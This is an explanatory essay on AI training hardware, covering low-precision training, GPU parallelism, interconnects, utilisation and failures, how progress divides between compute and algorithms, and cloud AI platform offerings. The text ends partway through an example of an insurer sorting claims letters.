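Peak speeds for different number formats are not comparable, though chip advertising often makes this easy to miss. Rubin is about 4 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, even though its peak figure of 50 petaFLOP/s is about 50 times the H100's 0.989. Rubin's figure also assumes "sparsity", meaning that many of the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. The H100's specification sheet likewise gives a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second "with sparsity". Training runs normally get no benefit from this feature, so the H100 figure to use is half that.

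For the smaller number formats, Rubin's arithmetic speed has also improved faster than its memory bandwidth. By the roofline formula, it needs a batch of about 210 tokens to reach its peak speed in 16-bit, but about 460 in 8-bit or 4-bit.

### Training with smaller numbers

AlexNet and its contemporaries used 32-bit numbers. A 16-bit number takes half the space, so the memory can deliver twice as many each second, and the circuits that multiply 16-bit numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Using 16 bits increases rounding error, but networks tolerate a good deal of it because each total is a sum of thousands of products, and random errors partly cancel.

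Developers have since moved from 16 bits to 8. According to *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek was the first to train a model as large as 671 billion weights using 8-bit numbers with a separate scale for each block, and low precision is now a standard technique for large language models. For its next major version, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company kept its 8-bit training system but adapted many of the weights to 4 bits in the last stage of training to make the finished model run faster.

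Training in 4 bits from the start is harder. Nvidia's 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To cover a wider range, each block of 16 numbers shares a scale, which the chip sets so that the largest number in the block becomes 6. If the largest is 0.6, the scale is 0.1. A value of 0.24 then becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2 and is scaled back to 0.2. But if the block also contains a 6, the scale is 1 and 0.24 rounds to zero, so one unusually large number can cause the small numbers in its block to be lost.

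NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes several remedies:

- Before rounding, the program mixes the numbers within each block by adding and subtracting them, which spreads out the large ones. It does the same to both matrices, so the mixing cancels out in their product.
- It rounds gradients at random in proportion to distance, so 2.4 becomes 2 six times out of ten and 3 the other four. The average stays right, and the errors don't all push the weights the same way.
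- It keeps about 15% of the layers, mostly the last ones, in 16-bit.

The program also keeps a master copy of the weights in 32 bits, because a typical update is far too small to change a 4-bit number. "4-bit training" means that most matrix multiplications take 4-bit inputs, while many other parts of training stay at higher precision.

Nvidia's researchers used this method to train a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, and trained a second copy in 8-bit for comparison. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit one 62.62%. The 4-bit model did slightly better on mathematics (86.9% against 86.2%) and worse on programming (56.7% against 59.5%), though the researchers suspected that noise in the tests explained the programming result. The 4-bit model's error in predicting the next token, the task both models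 were trained on, was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared 4-bit methods with 16-bit training on runs of up to a trillion tokens. The best combination finished with an error less than 1.2% higher for a model of 8 billion weights, and less than 0.81% higher for a mixture-of-experts model of 30 billion. When every layer of the smaller model was in 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. Short experiments are therefore a poor guide to whether a format will work in a long run.

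Nvidia later used 4-bit training for a full-scale product, Nemotron 3 Ultra. Its developers believe this is the largest stable 4-bit training run so far. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that they copied the model at three points in training, switched the copies to 16-bit and trained them a little further. The 4-bit model's error was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the copies. This is a weaker test than a comparison with a full 16-bit run, because all three copies had already trained on at least 5 trillion tokens in 4-bit, so it measures only the gain from switching to 16-bit partway through.

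Together these runs are good evidence that 4-bit training works, with a small loss of accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips that benefit, though Agrusa's co-authors include researchers at an Austrian institute and the software company Red Hat. The results also mainly concern accuracy rather than speed. A fourfold or greater advantage in peak speed shrinks in a real run, because the steps left in higher precision don't get faster.

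### Splitting a model across many GPUs

One GPU could not train a large model, however long it ran, because training needs more memory than one GPU has. In *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, Austin and colleagues count about 10 bytes of memory per weight for a common training method, most of it for running averages that the method uses to set the size of each update. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 700 gigabytes, more than twice what a Rubin GPU holds.

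The intermediate results from the forward pass take up still more memory, because they must be kept until the backward pass uses them. For a batch of 4 million tokens in a fairly large model, saving all of them would take 84 terabytes. Developers usually save only some and recompute the rest as needed. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* treats this as typical of large-scale training, in which engineers constantly trade off computation, communication and memory.

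There are several ways to divide the work, and they differ in what the GPUs have to send each other.

| Method | What each GPU holds | What it sends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data parallelism | The whole model | Gradients |
| Fully sharded data parallelism | A slice of every layer, for storage | Weights and gradients |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer, for computing | Intermediate results, in every layer |
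| Pipeline parallelism | A few whole layers | Intermediate results, between groups of layers |

In **data parallelism**, each GPU has a full copy of the model and runs the forward and backward passes on a different share of the batch, producing its own gradients. The GPUs then sum their gradients over the network, in an operation called an all-reduce, and each receives the total. They all make the same update, so their copies stay identical. A GPU can send the gradients for the last layers while it is still computing those for earlier ones, which avoids much of the communication delay.

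The gradients are the same size however many examples went into them. If a developer doubles the number of GPUs and keeps the batch the same size, each GPU has half as much arithmetic to do but just as much data to send. Austin and colleagues calculate that a TPU v5p, one of Google's chips, needs at least 850 tokens per step to avoid waiting for the network when it uses all its links. A batch of 16 million tokens could therefore keep up to about 18,800 chips busy. A larger batch could occupy more chips, but beyond some size the extra examples improve each update very little.

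Fully sharded data parallelism saves memory by having each GPU permanently store only a slice of the weights and running averages. Just before computing a layer, the GPUs send one another their slices of its weights so that each has the whole layer, and afterwards they discard the slices they received.

**Tensor parallelism** splits a matrix multiplication across GPUs. In the rent network, one GPU could hold unit A and another unit B. For the first flat, the first GPU computes 7 and multiplies it by A's output weight of 1 to get 7. The second computes 4 and multiplies it by B's output weight of 0.5 to get 2. The GPUs must then exchange these results and add them to get the answer, 9. AlexNet's two gaming cards worked in a similar way, each holding half the units.

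The GPUs have to make such an exchange in every layer, in both the forward and backward pass, and can't start the next step until it finishes. Austin and colleagues find that, for most models on the TPU v5p, splitting a layer more than 8 to 16 ways makes communication the bottleneck. *Part 4.1* of the UvA DL Notebooks, a University of Amsterdam course, notes that developers often restrict tensor parallelism to chips inside one node, a group of chips with especially fast links.

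**Pipeline parallelism** gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, consecutive layers of the model. The first group processes the examples and passes its results to the second, and so on to the last. The errors then travel back in the opposite direction. The groups send little data, so this works over slower links, but they are often idle. With four groups and a single batch, only one group works at a time, so each is idle 75% of the time. Splitting the batch into 12 pieces cuts this to about 20%, because the first group can start on the second piece while the next group handles the first. DeepSeek's engineers reduced the idle time further by rearranging the backward pass so that its two matrix multiplications fill the gaps.

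Large training runs combine these methods. Mixture-of-experts models often need another, in which different GPUs hold different experts and the program sends each token to the right GPU and back.

### Why the links matter

The roofline also applies to a network, with link speed in place of memory bandwidth. In an example by Austin and colleagues, two chips share one matrix multiplication, each performing up to 197 trillion FLOPs a second and sending 45 gigabytes a second to the other. The chips stay busy only if they split the matrices along a dimension larger than about 8,800. Over a link of one gigabit a second, a common speed for office networks, that dimension would have to be about 3 million. No real layer is close to that wide, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

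This is why Coates and colleagues bought InfiniBand for their 2013 experiment. At up to 56 gigabits a second, it could send a gigabyte of weights in about a seventh of a second. They estimated that ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds. Nvidia's current system joins 72 Rubin GPUs in one rack with the company's own connection, NVLink, which runs at 3 terabytes a second per GPU and can send a gigabyte in less than a millisecond. Between racks, each GPU's connection runs at 0.45 terabytes a second, counting both directions, so the same gigabyte takes four or five milliseconds.

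Models have also grown, and the gradients of one with 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. Sending one copy over gigabit Ethernet would take nearly 20 minutes. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a whole training step at Meta takes about 20 seconds.

Meta's cluster spans several buildings. A message between GPUs in different racks of the same zone takes 7 times as long to arrive as one within a rack. Between zones it takes 15 times as long, and between buildings 30 times as long. Meta therefore keeps each complete copy of the model, which is spread over thousands of GPUs, within one zone or building. Only gradients travel between copies, because data parallelism tolerates delay best.

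A hundred thousand GPUs scattered among many owners would have the same total peak speed as this cluster, but they could not train one model nearly as fast with these methods. Developers of the largest models therefore need one of the relatively few suppliers that can connect a very large number of GPUs in one place.

### Utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run uses for useful arithmetic. Engineers calculate it by dividing the FLOPs the run needs, from the 6 × weights × tokens rule, by the FLOPs the chips could do at full speed in the same time. For a model with 13 billion weights, a batch of 3 million tokens takes 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. A set of 4,096 TPUs at full speed could do that in about 0.12 seconds. Austin and colleagues assume utilisation of 40% or 50% in their worked examples, and at 40% the batch takes about 0.3 seconds.

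Some of the loss happens inside each chip. Austin and colleagues write that H100s usually reach only 80 to 85% of their claimed peak, and TPUs about 95%, though Google designs TPUs and has an interest in the comparison. Steps other than matrix multiplication have low arithmetic intensity, so memory speed limits them. Recomputing discarded results also lowers utilisation, because the rule doesn't count it as useful work. A GPU that repeats the whole forward pass does 8 FLOPs per weight, of which only 6 count, so its utilisation can't exceed 75%. Waiting for other chips accounts for much of the rest of the loss.

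A training run can get faster even as its utilisation falls, because utilisation is measured against the GPU's peak speed, which depends on the number format. If a developer moved a run on Rubin GPUs from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and utilisation fell from 50% to 25%, the run would still be more than twice as fast.

Training the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model would take about 12 days on 16,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Meta used that many GPUs to train the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs.

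### When GPUs fail

Utilisation figures usually cover only the time when a run is working, but very large runs often stop. In ordinary data parallelism every GPU needs the sum of all the gradients, so if one GPU fails, all the others have to wait. The operators then replace the faulty machine, reload the last saved copy of the weights and repeat the work done since then.

With so many parts, failures are frequent even if each part rarely fails. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software for communication between GPUs, cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each network link fails once in five years on average. Five years is about 44,000 hours, so with 100,000 links the first failure can be expected in less than half an hour. Links can also slow down without failing, and one slow link can hold up the whole run. Slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average.

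Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta's training run on about 32,000 GPUs was making progress 95 to 97% of the time. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, and the most common single cause was the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, at 23%.

At 100,000 GPUs, failures were estimated to occur every 18 minutes. Restarting took up to 10 minutes, partly because setting up all the connections between GPUs took about 200 seconds, up from 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs. That would leave only 8 minutes in every 18, or 44%, for training. The proposed remedy is to restart only the copy of the model that contains the failed GPU while the other copies keep training. The restarted copy fetches the current weights from the others and contributes a gradient of zero until it has caught up. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

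The size of the gain depends on the 18-minute figure, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller run. In that run, Meta recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs to a server, the same rate at 100,000 GPUs would mean one interruption about every 50 minutes, and the old method would already be productive about 80% of the time. Larger clusters may fail more often per server, but Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also tested the effect on the model's accuracy with only 256 GPUs, found no significant harm, and extrapolated from that.

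The hardest faults to handle don't stop the run. A slightly defective chip can return wrong answers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* cites Meta's report of six interruptions from this cause in 54 days, and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. In the run on 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped above 10 million.

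## How much of deep learning's progress is due to hardware?

Most of deep learning's progress has depended on using more hardware, and only a minority on faster chips. The largest training run of 2026 took more than 500 million times as much arithmetic as AlexNet, and developers achieved this increase mainly by buying more chips and running them for longer. Studies of language models usually attribute more of the progress to this growth in compute than to better algorithms. Their percentages are less certain than they look, because some of the best algorithms help much only with a lot of compute.

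### The growth in training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% range 4 to 6). For a long time, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since passed it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOPs for Astra, based on Epoch AI's estimates. That is about 50 million times as much as OpenAI's GPT-1 needed in 2018. The two gaming cards that trained AlexNet could have done at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in six days.

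Outsiders have to estimate most of these numbers. When a developer reveals too little about its chips or data, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When the group tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could change the ranking of the largest training runs, but it has little effect on a trend that covers a factor of 10,000.

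Epoch AI has split the growth since 2018 into three factors that multiply together. Each share in the table is the logarithm of one factor divided by the logarithm of the total growth, which is the usual way to divide up a product.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More chips | 1.69 times | about 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 times | about 33% |
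| Faster chips | 1.41 times | about 27% |

Better utilisation may have added another 10% a year, though only 22 of the models had usable figures.

Money pays for all three parts, so it isn't a fourth. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying these gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in compute. By this calculation, about three quarters of the growth comes from higher spending and a quarter from better-value chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that cost grew more slowly, 2.4-fold a year since 2016, but spending would still be the largest factor.

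Epoch AI calculates that if a training run would take more than about nine months, a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. The trend towards longer runs could reach that limit around 2027. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take 100,000 H100s nearly nine months at 40% utilisation. Zunko (2026), on the Japanese games site Game Spark, reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, so it presumably had chips faster than the H100, or many more than 100,000 of them.

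### What more compute buys

Developers spend this much because the returns have been fairly predictable. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the average error in predicting the next token, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants. With Hoffmann and colleagues' values, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has an error of 1.94, of which 1.69 is unavoidable. Making both the model and the dataset ten times as large takes 100 times the compute and reduces the avoidable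 part from 0.25 to 0.12, and halving it again takes about another hundredfold increase.

A lower error is worth paying for only if the model also becomes more useful. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning that Nvidia used for its 4-bit model. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% of answers right to about 69%.

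### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same error with less compute, so researchers express its value as a multiple of compute. A method that needs half as much compute, for example, is worth the same as doubling the compute available to the old method.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated this from 231 models tested on the same collections of text between 2012 and 2023. It used the formula above but let each weight and each token count for more as the years passed, at a constant rate fitted to the data. By its estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Between 2014 and 2023, that reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000. The compute used to train models grew about a millionfold over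 the same period, which accounts for about 60% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

They also compared pairs of models, averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. They attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40% to algorithms. For example, scale accounted for 81% of the improvement from a simple 2012 network to OpenAI's GPT-3.

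Later studies also found that compute contributed more than algorithms, though by different amounts. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity (2025)* measured how long people took to complete consulting, data analysis and management tasks with help from various models, and attributed 56% of the time saved to compute and 44% to algorithms. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance among the top models. In their data, compute at the frontier had grown about 5,000-fold, while progress shared across the field was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

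The 5,000-fold increase in compute is hard to reconcile with the two models they compare most closely, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Llama 2 took about 8 × 10²³ FLOPs by the usual rule, and Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, only 76 times as much. They may have started from an earlier and smaller model, or assumed a much larger GPT-4.5. If the increase was 76-fold, compute would account for about two thirds of the growth, leaving aside differences between companies. That is close to Ho and colleagues' figure.

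Algorithms matter much more for models below the frontier. The compute that a major developer needed to reach a modest score on the same test fell 50-fold in about two years. A company that wants a model as good as last year's best therefore depends much less on hardware than one trying to build the best model.

### Gains that appear only at scale

All of these estimates treat algorithms and compute as separate factors. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions saved less than half the compute. Combined with other researchers' measurements of the gains from better data and other improvements, they made training less than 100 times more efficient, which left most of the estimated 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

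Much of the missing gain seems to come from the switch to transformers. Before 2017 the standard network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. By extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

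The second change was in how developers divided their compute between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase into larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The difference is small for small models, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the scale of 2023 it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the gains they could account for.

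The experiments were tiny. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million weights, and the figure of 352 depends on extending the LSTM curve about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that hardly anyone has worked out how best to scale up an LSTM, so a better-tuned one might narrow the gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)*, which measured algorithmic progress from existing models, could not check the effect because too few suitable models covered a wide enough range of compute. The exact multiples are therefore unreliable, but the transformer's advantage did grow between the two measured points.

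If that pattern holds, there may be no correct way to divide the credit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* sets out two simple models of AI capability, C, in terms of algorithm quality, A, and training compute, T:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

In the first case, making algorithms ten times better always makes C ten times larger. In the second, better algorithms help only up to the level that compute can exploit. Suppose algorithms (A) and compute (T) both start at 1. Raising A to 10 does nothing while T is still 1. Raising T to 10 as well takes C from 1 to 100, so compute seems responsible for the whole gain. But if T rises first, C goes to 10, and raising A then takes it to 100. Each change multiplies C by ten, so algorithms and compute seem equally responsible. Averaging over the two orders, as Ho and colleagues did with their factors, gives compute three quarters of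 the credit. That share is a convention for dividing up a joint effect, and a government could not use it to predict what would happen if it cut off the supply of chips.

Abundant compute may also have led researchers to algorithms that make good use of it. If compute had stayed scarce, they might have looked harder for methods that work well with little of it. Discovering new algorithms also takes compute, since an idea that helps only at large scale looks ordinary in a small experiment.

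### Data and talent

"Algorithmic progress" in these studies covers everything except compute, including better data. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate the effect of cleaner data from that of an algorithm that learns more from the same data. In a later newsletter essay for Epoch AI, Ho argues that data may account for most of the gains. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability now falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Over the nearly six years from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, that would mean a millionfold improvement. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain it. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web text to filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

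Some of that data took compute to produce. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of a model called BERT with 3% of the compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Epoch AI raises the same problem for any model that learns from text generated by a larger one, and doesn't settle how to count the larger model's compute.

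The contribution of skilled people is harder to measure. Mertens and colleagues come closest, with an estimate of how much performance each developer got from a given amount of compute. These differences between companies explained about 14% of the variation in performance across all 809 models. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, but at least some of that advantage probably came from the compute used to train other models, because Microsoft's small Phi models learned partly from text that larger models had written. Efficiency also varied about 41-fold between models from the same company, which suggests that no company has a method it can apply at will. Companies also have to divide their budgets between staff and chips, which Cottier and colleagues found were the two largest costs of developing models such as GPT-4.

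### DeepSeek and cheaper training

The best-known case of a developer doing more with less computation is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. This mixture-of-experts model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open-weight model a few months earlier, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ by Epoch AI's estimate, more than 11 times as much, yet DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat it on most tests.

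DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours to train V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this came to $5.6 million. The number of hours is plausible, since it implies that each chip did useful work at about a third of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek said the $5.6 million covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments, but many news stories treated it as the cost of developing the model, or even of building the company's whole AI programme. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware since it began. Later that year, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into its reasoning model R1 had cost $294,000, excluding the cost of V3 itself.

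Later work also makes DeepSeek look less exceptional. Mertens and colleagues estimate that its models used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those of small developers, far below Microsoft's figure. An 11-fold saving is also less surprising when the compute needed for a given level of performance falls severalfold each year, though Llama 3.1 was only five months older. DeepSeek showed that a skilled team with limited access to chips could get close to the frontier at a much lower cost per run. The run still needed 2,048 GPUs for about two months, and it relied on a company that owned many more for experiments.

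Efficiency gains have reduced the leading labs' demand for compute only briefly. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, though it had usually used about 100 times more for each new generation. Epoch AI predicted that this would be an exception, and GPT-6 Astra has proved it right.

### The hardware lottery

The studies so far estimate how much the winning algorithms contributed, but Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, asked why those algorithms won. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, she argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the hardware and software of its day, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. The CPUs of the 1980s and 1990s were bad at running neural networks, and for two decades most of the field took this as a failure of the idea. Hooker thought specialised chips would make the problem worse, because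 most methods run tolerably on a general-purpose CPU, while a chip built for matrix multiplication runs anything else much less efficiently.

The transformer seems to have succeeded partly because it suits GPUs. An LSTM has to finish one token before it can start the next, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in sequence and leaves much of a GPU idle. During training, a transformer processes all 1,000 tokens at once. Vaswani and colleagues at Google gave this as a main reason for the design in 2017, and trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight GPUs.

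But a good fit with GPUs can't be the whole explanation. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two designs by FLOPs, a measure that doesn't depend on how fast a chip performs them, and the transformer still came out ahead by a factor of 7.9 to 29. A weaker form of Hooker's argument still holds. The transformer's lead grows with scale, researchers reached that scale on GPUs, and they have since spent years tuning transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. The LSTM might have come closer on another kind of chip, though nothing in the evidence suggests that it would have won.

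Other methods have suffered because they suit the hardware poorly. Capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton promoted as a better way to recognise objects from different angles, replace single numbers with small vectors and matrices. Barham and Isard, two Google researchers, reported in 2019 that these ran badly on both GPUs and TPUs, because compilers and libraries handled only a short list of standard operations well. Pruning, which sets most of a network's weights to zero, can remove much of the arithmetic with little loss of accuracy, but if the zeros are scattered at random, a GPU takes about as long as before. Hooker's claim is hard to test because researchers run few large experiments on methods that lose out in this way. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have beaten the alternatives on hardware that suited them better.

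Engineers also redesign hardware to fit ideas that succeed. Nvidia added tensor cores in 2017, after neural networks had become a large market, and has since added 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic for them. In 2020 it added circuits for pruned networks, though these work only if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Researchers also change their models to suit the hardware. The first version of Mamba, a recent descendant of the LSTM's approach, made little use of tensor cores, so its designers, Dao and Gu, reworked the central step as matrix multiplication, which made that step 2 to 8 times as fast.

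This reply is right about methods that have already produced results. A new chip takes years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, and a company won't spend that on a method with no results. A new method therefore has to get its first results on chips designed for something else, as deep learning did on gaming cards.

### Without cheap gaming GPUs

Around 2010, a GPU trained neural networks roughly 3 to 10 times as fast as a well-programmed CPU. If video games had never created a market for GPUs, and CPUs had kept doubling in speed every two years, a researcher on a fixed budget would have waited about three to seven years for the same performance. A university group would then have built a network like AlexNet sometime between 2015 and 2019, instead of in 2012. Better algorithms might have shortened the wait. Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI found that by 2019 researchers could match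 AlexNet with 44 times less compute, but those researchers had found most of the savings by experimenting on GPUs.

Without GPUs, a delay of several years in the early 2010s seems more plausible than either no effect or no deep learning. Google's CPU experiment suggests that companies with data centres would have waited less, and ImageNet's labelled photographs would have existed anyway. Work by small groups would most likely have been lost, along with everything that followed from their success, including later investment in larger models.

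Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, which shows that GPUs are no longer essential, even at the frontier. This is much weaker evidence that GPUs were inessential in 2012, because Google began designing TPUs only in 2013, after calculating that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double the computing load on its data centres. The speech-recognition networks in that calculation came partly from university research done on GPUs.

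## What do cloud AI platforms sell to businesses?

Cloud companies sell businesses machines with GPUs for deep learning, tools that run such machines for them, and finished models that answer requests over the internet. Firms that rent the machines need to know a good deal about GPUs, but those that use a finished model need no such knowledge, and the model may not run on GPUs at all. Most firms still buy none of these. In 2025, only one in five EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI.

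### Machines, tools and models

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, began renting out machines with GPUs in November 2010. According to AWS's *New EC2 Instance Type*, each machine had two Nvidia Tesla cards with 3 gigabytes of memory apiece, the same amount as each of the gaming cards that trained AlexNet two years later. Amazon (2010) said that many organisations had been unable to use GPUs because the hardware was expensive and difficult to run. Customers could now use them without upfront investment, but they had to install Nvidia's driver and either write CUDA code or find a program that someone else had adapted for GPUs.

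The machines are now far more powerful, but the division of labour is much the same. The cloud company looks after the building, power, network and hardware. The customer chooses the machine, loads the software and data, runs the training, restarts it after a failure and switches everything off afterwards, since the cloud company charges for the GPU even when it is idle.

In November 2017 Amazon took over some of that work with SageMaker. AWS's *Introducing Amazon SageMaker* (2017) describes hosted notebooks, which are web pages where data scientists write and run code, connected to the data the customer already stores with Amazon. When the customer starts a training run, the service sets up the machines, runs the program, saves the weights and shuts the machines down. It can then host the finished model so the customer's other software can send it new data. Customers can use Amazon's algorithms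 or their own, according to AWS's *What is Amazon SageMaker AI?* They still have to supply the examples, choose what to predict and decide whether the result is good enough.

A customer who buys a finished model needs no training data. Microsoft offered OpenAI's models to invited customers from November 2021 and more widely from January 2023, though firms still had to apply and describe their intended use, according to gHacks' *Microsoft Azure OpenAI service is now available* (2023). Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock, opened in September 2023 with models from AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Stability AI and Amazon itself (AWS, 2023).

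To use such a model, the customer's program sends it a request through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format that lets one program use another. The request might contain a letter and a question about it. The answer usually comes back within seconds, and the bill depends on the number of tokens sent and received. The customer still has to write the instructions, connect the model to its own systems, decide who may use it and check the answers.

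The companies often rename these products. Amazon renamed SageMaker to SageMaker AI in December 2024 and now uses the old name for a wider collection of data and AI services, including Bedrock. Microsoft Foundry used to be called Azure AI Studio. Google made Vertex AI part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on 22 April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The table gives the names in use at the end of 2026.

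| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rented machines | EC2 | Azure Virtual Machines | Compute Engine |
| Managed tools | SageMaker AI | Azure Machine Learning | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform |
| Finished models | Bedrock | Foundry Models | Model Garden, in the same platform |

### Ways to pay

Cloud companies rent out the same GPU under several arrangements, which differ in what each side promises.

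| Arrangement | What the customer agrees to | What the cloud company agrees to | Suitable for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-demand | Pay for the time used | Nothing about whether a machine will be free | Experiments |
| Spot | Lose the machine at short notice if the company wants it back | Rent out spare capacity at a discount | Training runs that save their progress often |
| Reserved | Pay for certain machines for a set period, used or not | Keep those machines available | Steady work |
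| Committed spend | Spend a minimum amount, usually over a year or more | Lower prices or extra services | Firms that buy many cloud services |

A customer can use reserved machines to meet a spending commitment. Carpinelli and colleagues note that negotiated contracts often include dedicated support and guarantees about security and data handling. AI developers make much larger commitments. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, describes five-year contracts in which the customer pays for the machines whether it uses them or not.

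Finished models come with a similar range of options, measured in tokens instead of hours. In November 2026, Google Cloud listed ordinary, priority and off-peak pay-as-you-go options, as well as batch processing for large numbers of requests. Its deferred tier halves the price for customers who can wait, with a target turnaround of 24 hours. A firm with heavy, steady use can instead reserve "provisioned throughput", a fixed number of tokens per second. One unit for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a fast model for everyday work, provides 685 tokens a second, or about 59 million a day. Microsoft also sells reserved throughput and lets customers use it across models from several developers, including OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek.

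### An insurer sorts its letters

Suppose an insurer receives 5,000 claims letters a day and wants software to send each one to the motor, home, travel or injury team. Each letter, together with the instructions for the model, is about 600 tokens, or 3 million tokens a day in total. The insurer could call a finished model through an API, adapt an open-weight model (one whose trained weights anyone can download), or train its own model.

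Calling a model is the quickest way to start. A programmer could write a description of the four teams, send it with each letter and have a trial running within days. The insurer would need a few hundred letters that staff have already sorted, but only to measure how often the model is wrong. The insurer would not need reserved throughput, because a single unit of Gemini 4 Hydrogen could process the day's letters in about an hour and a quarter.

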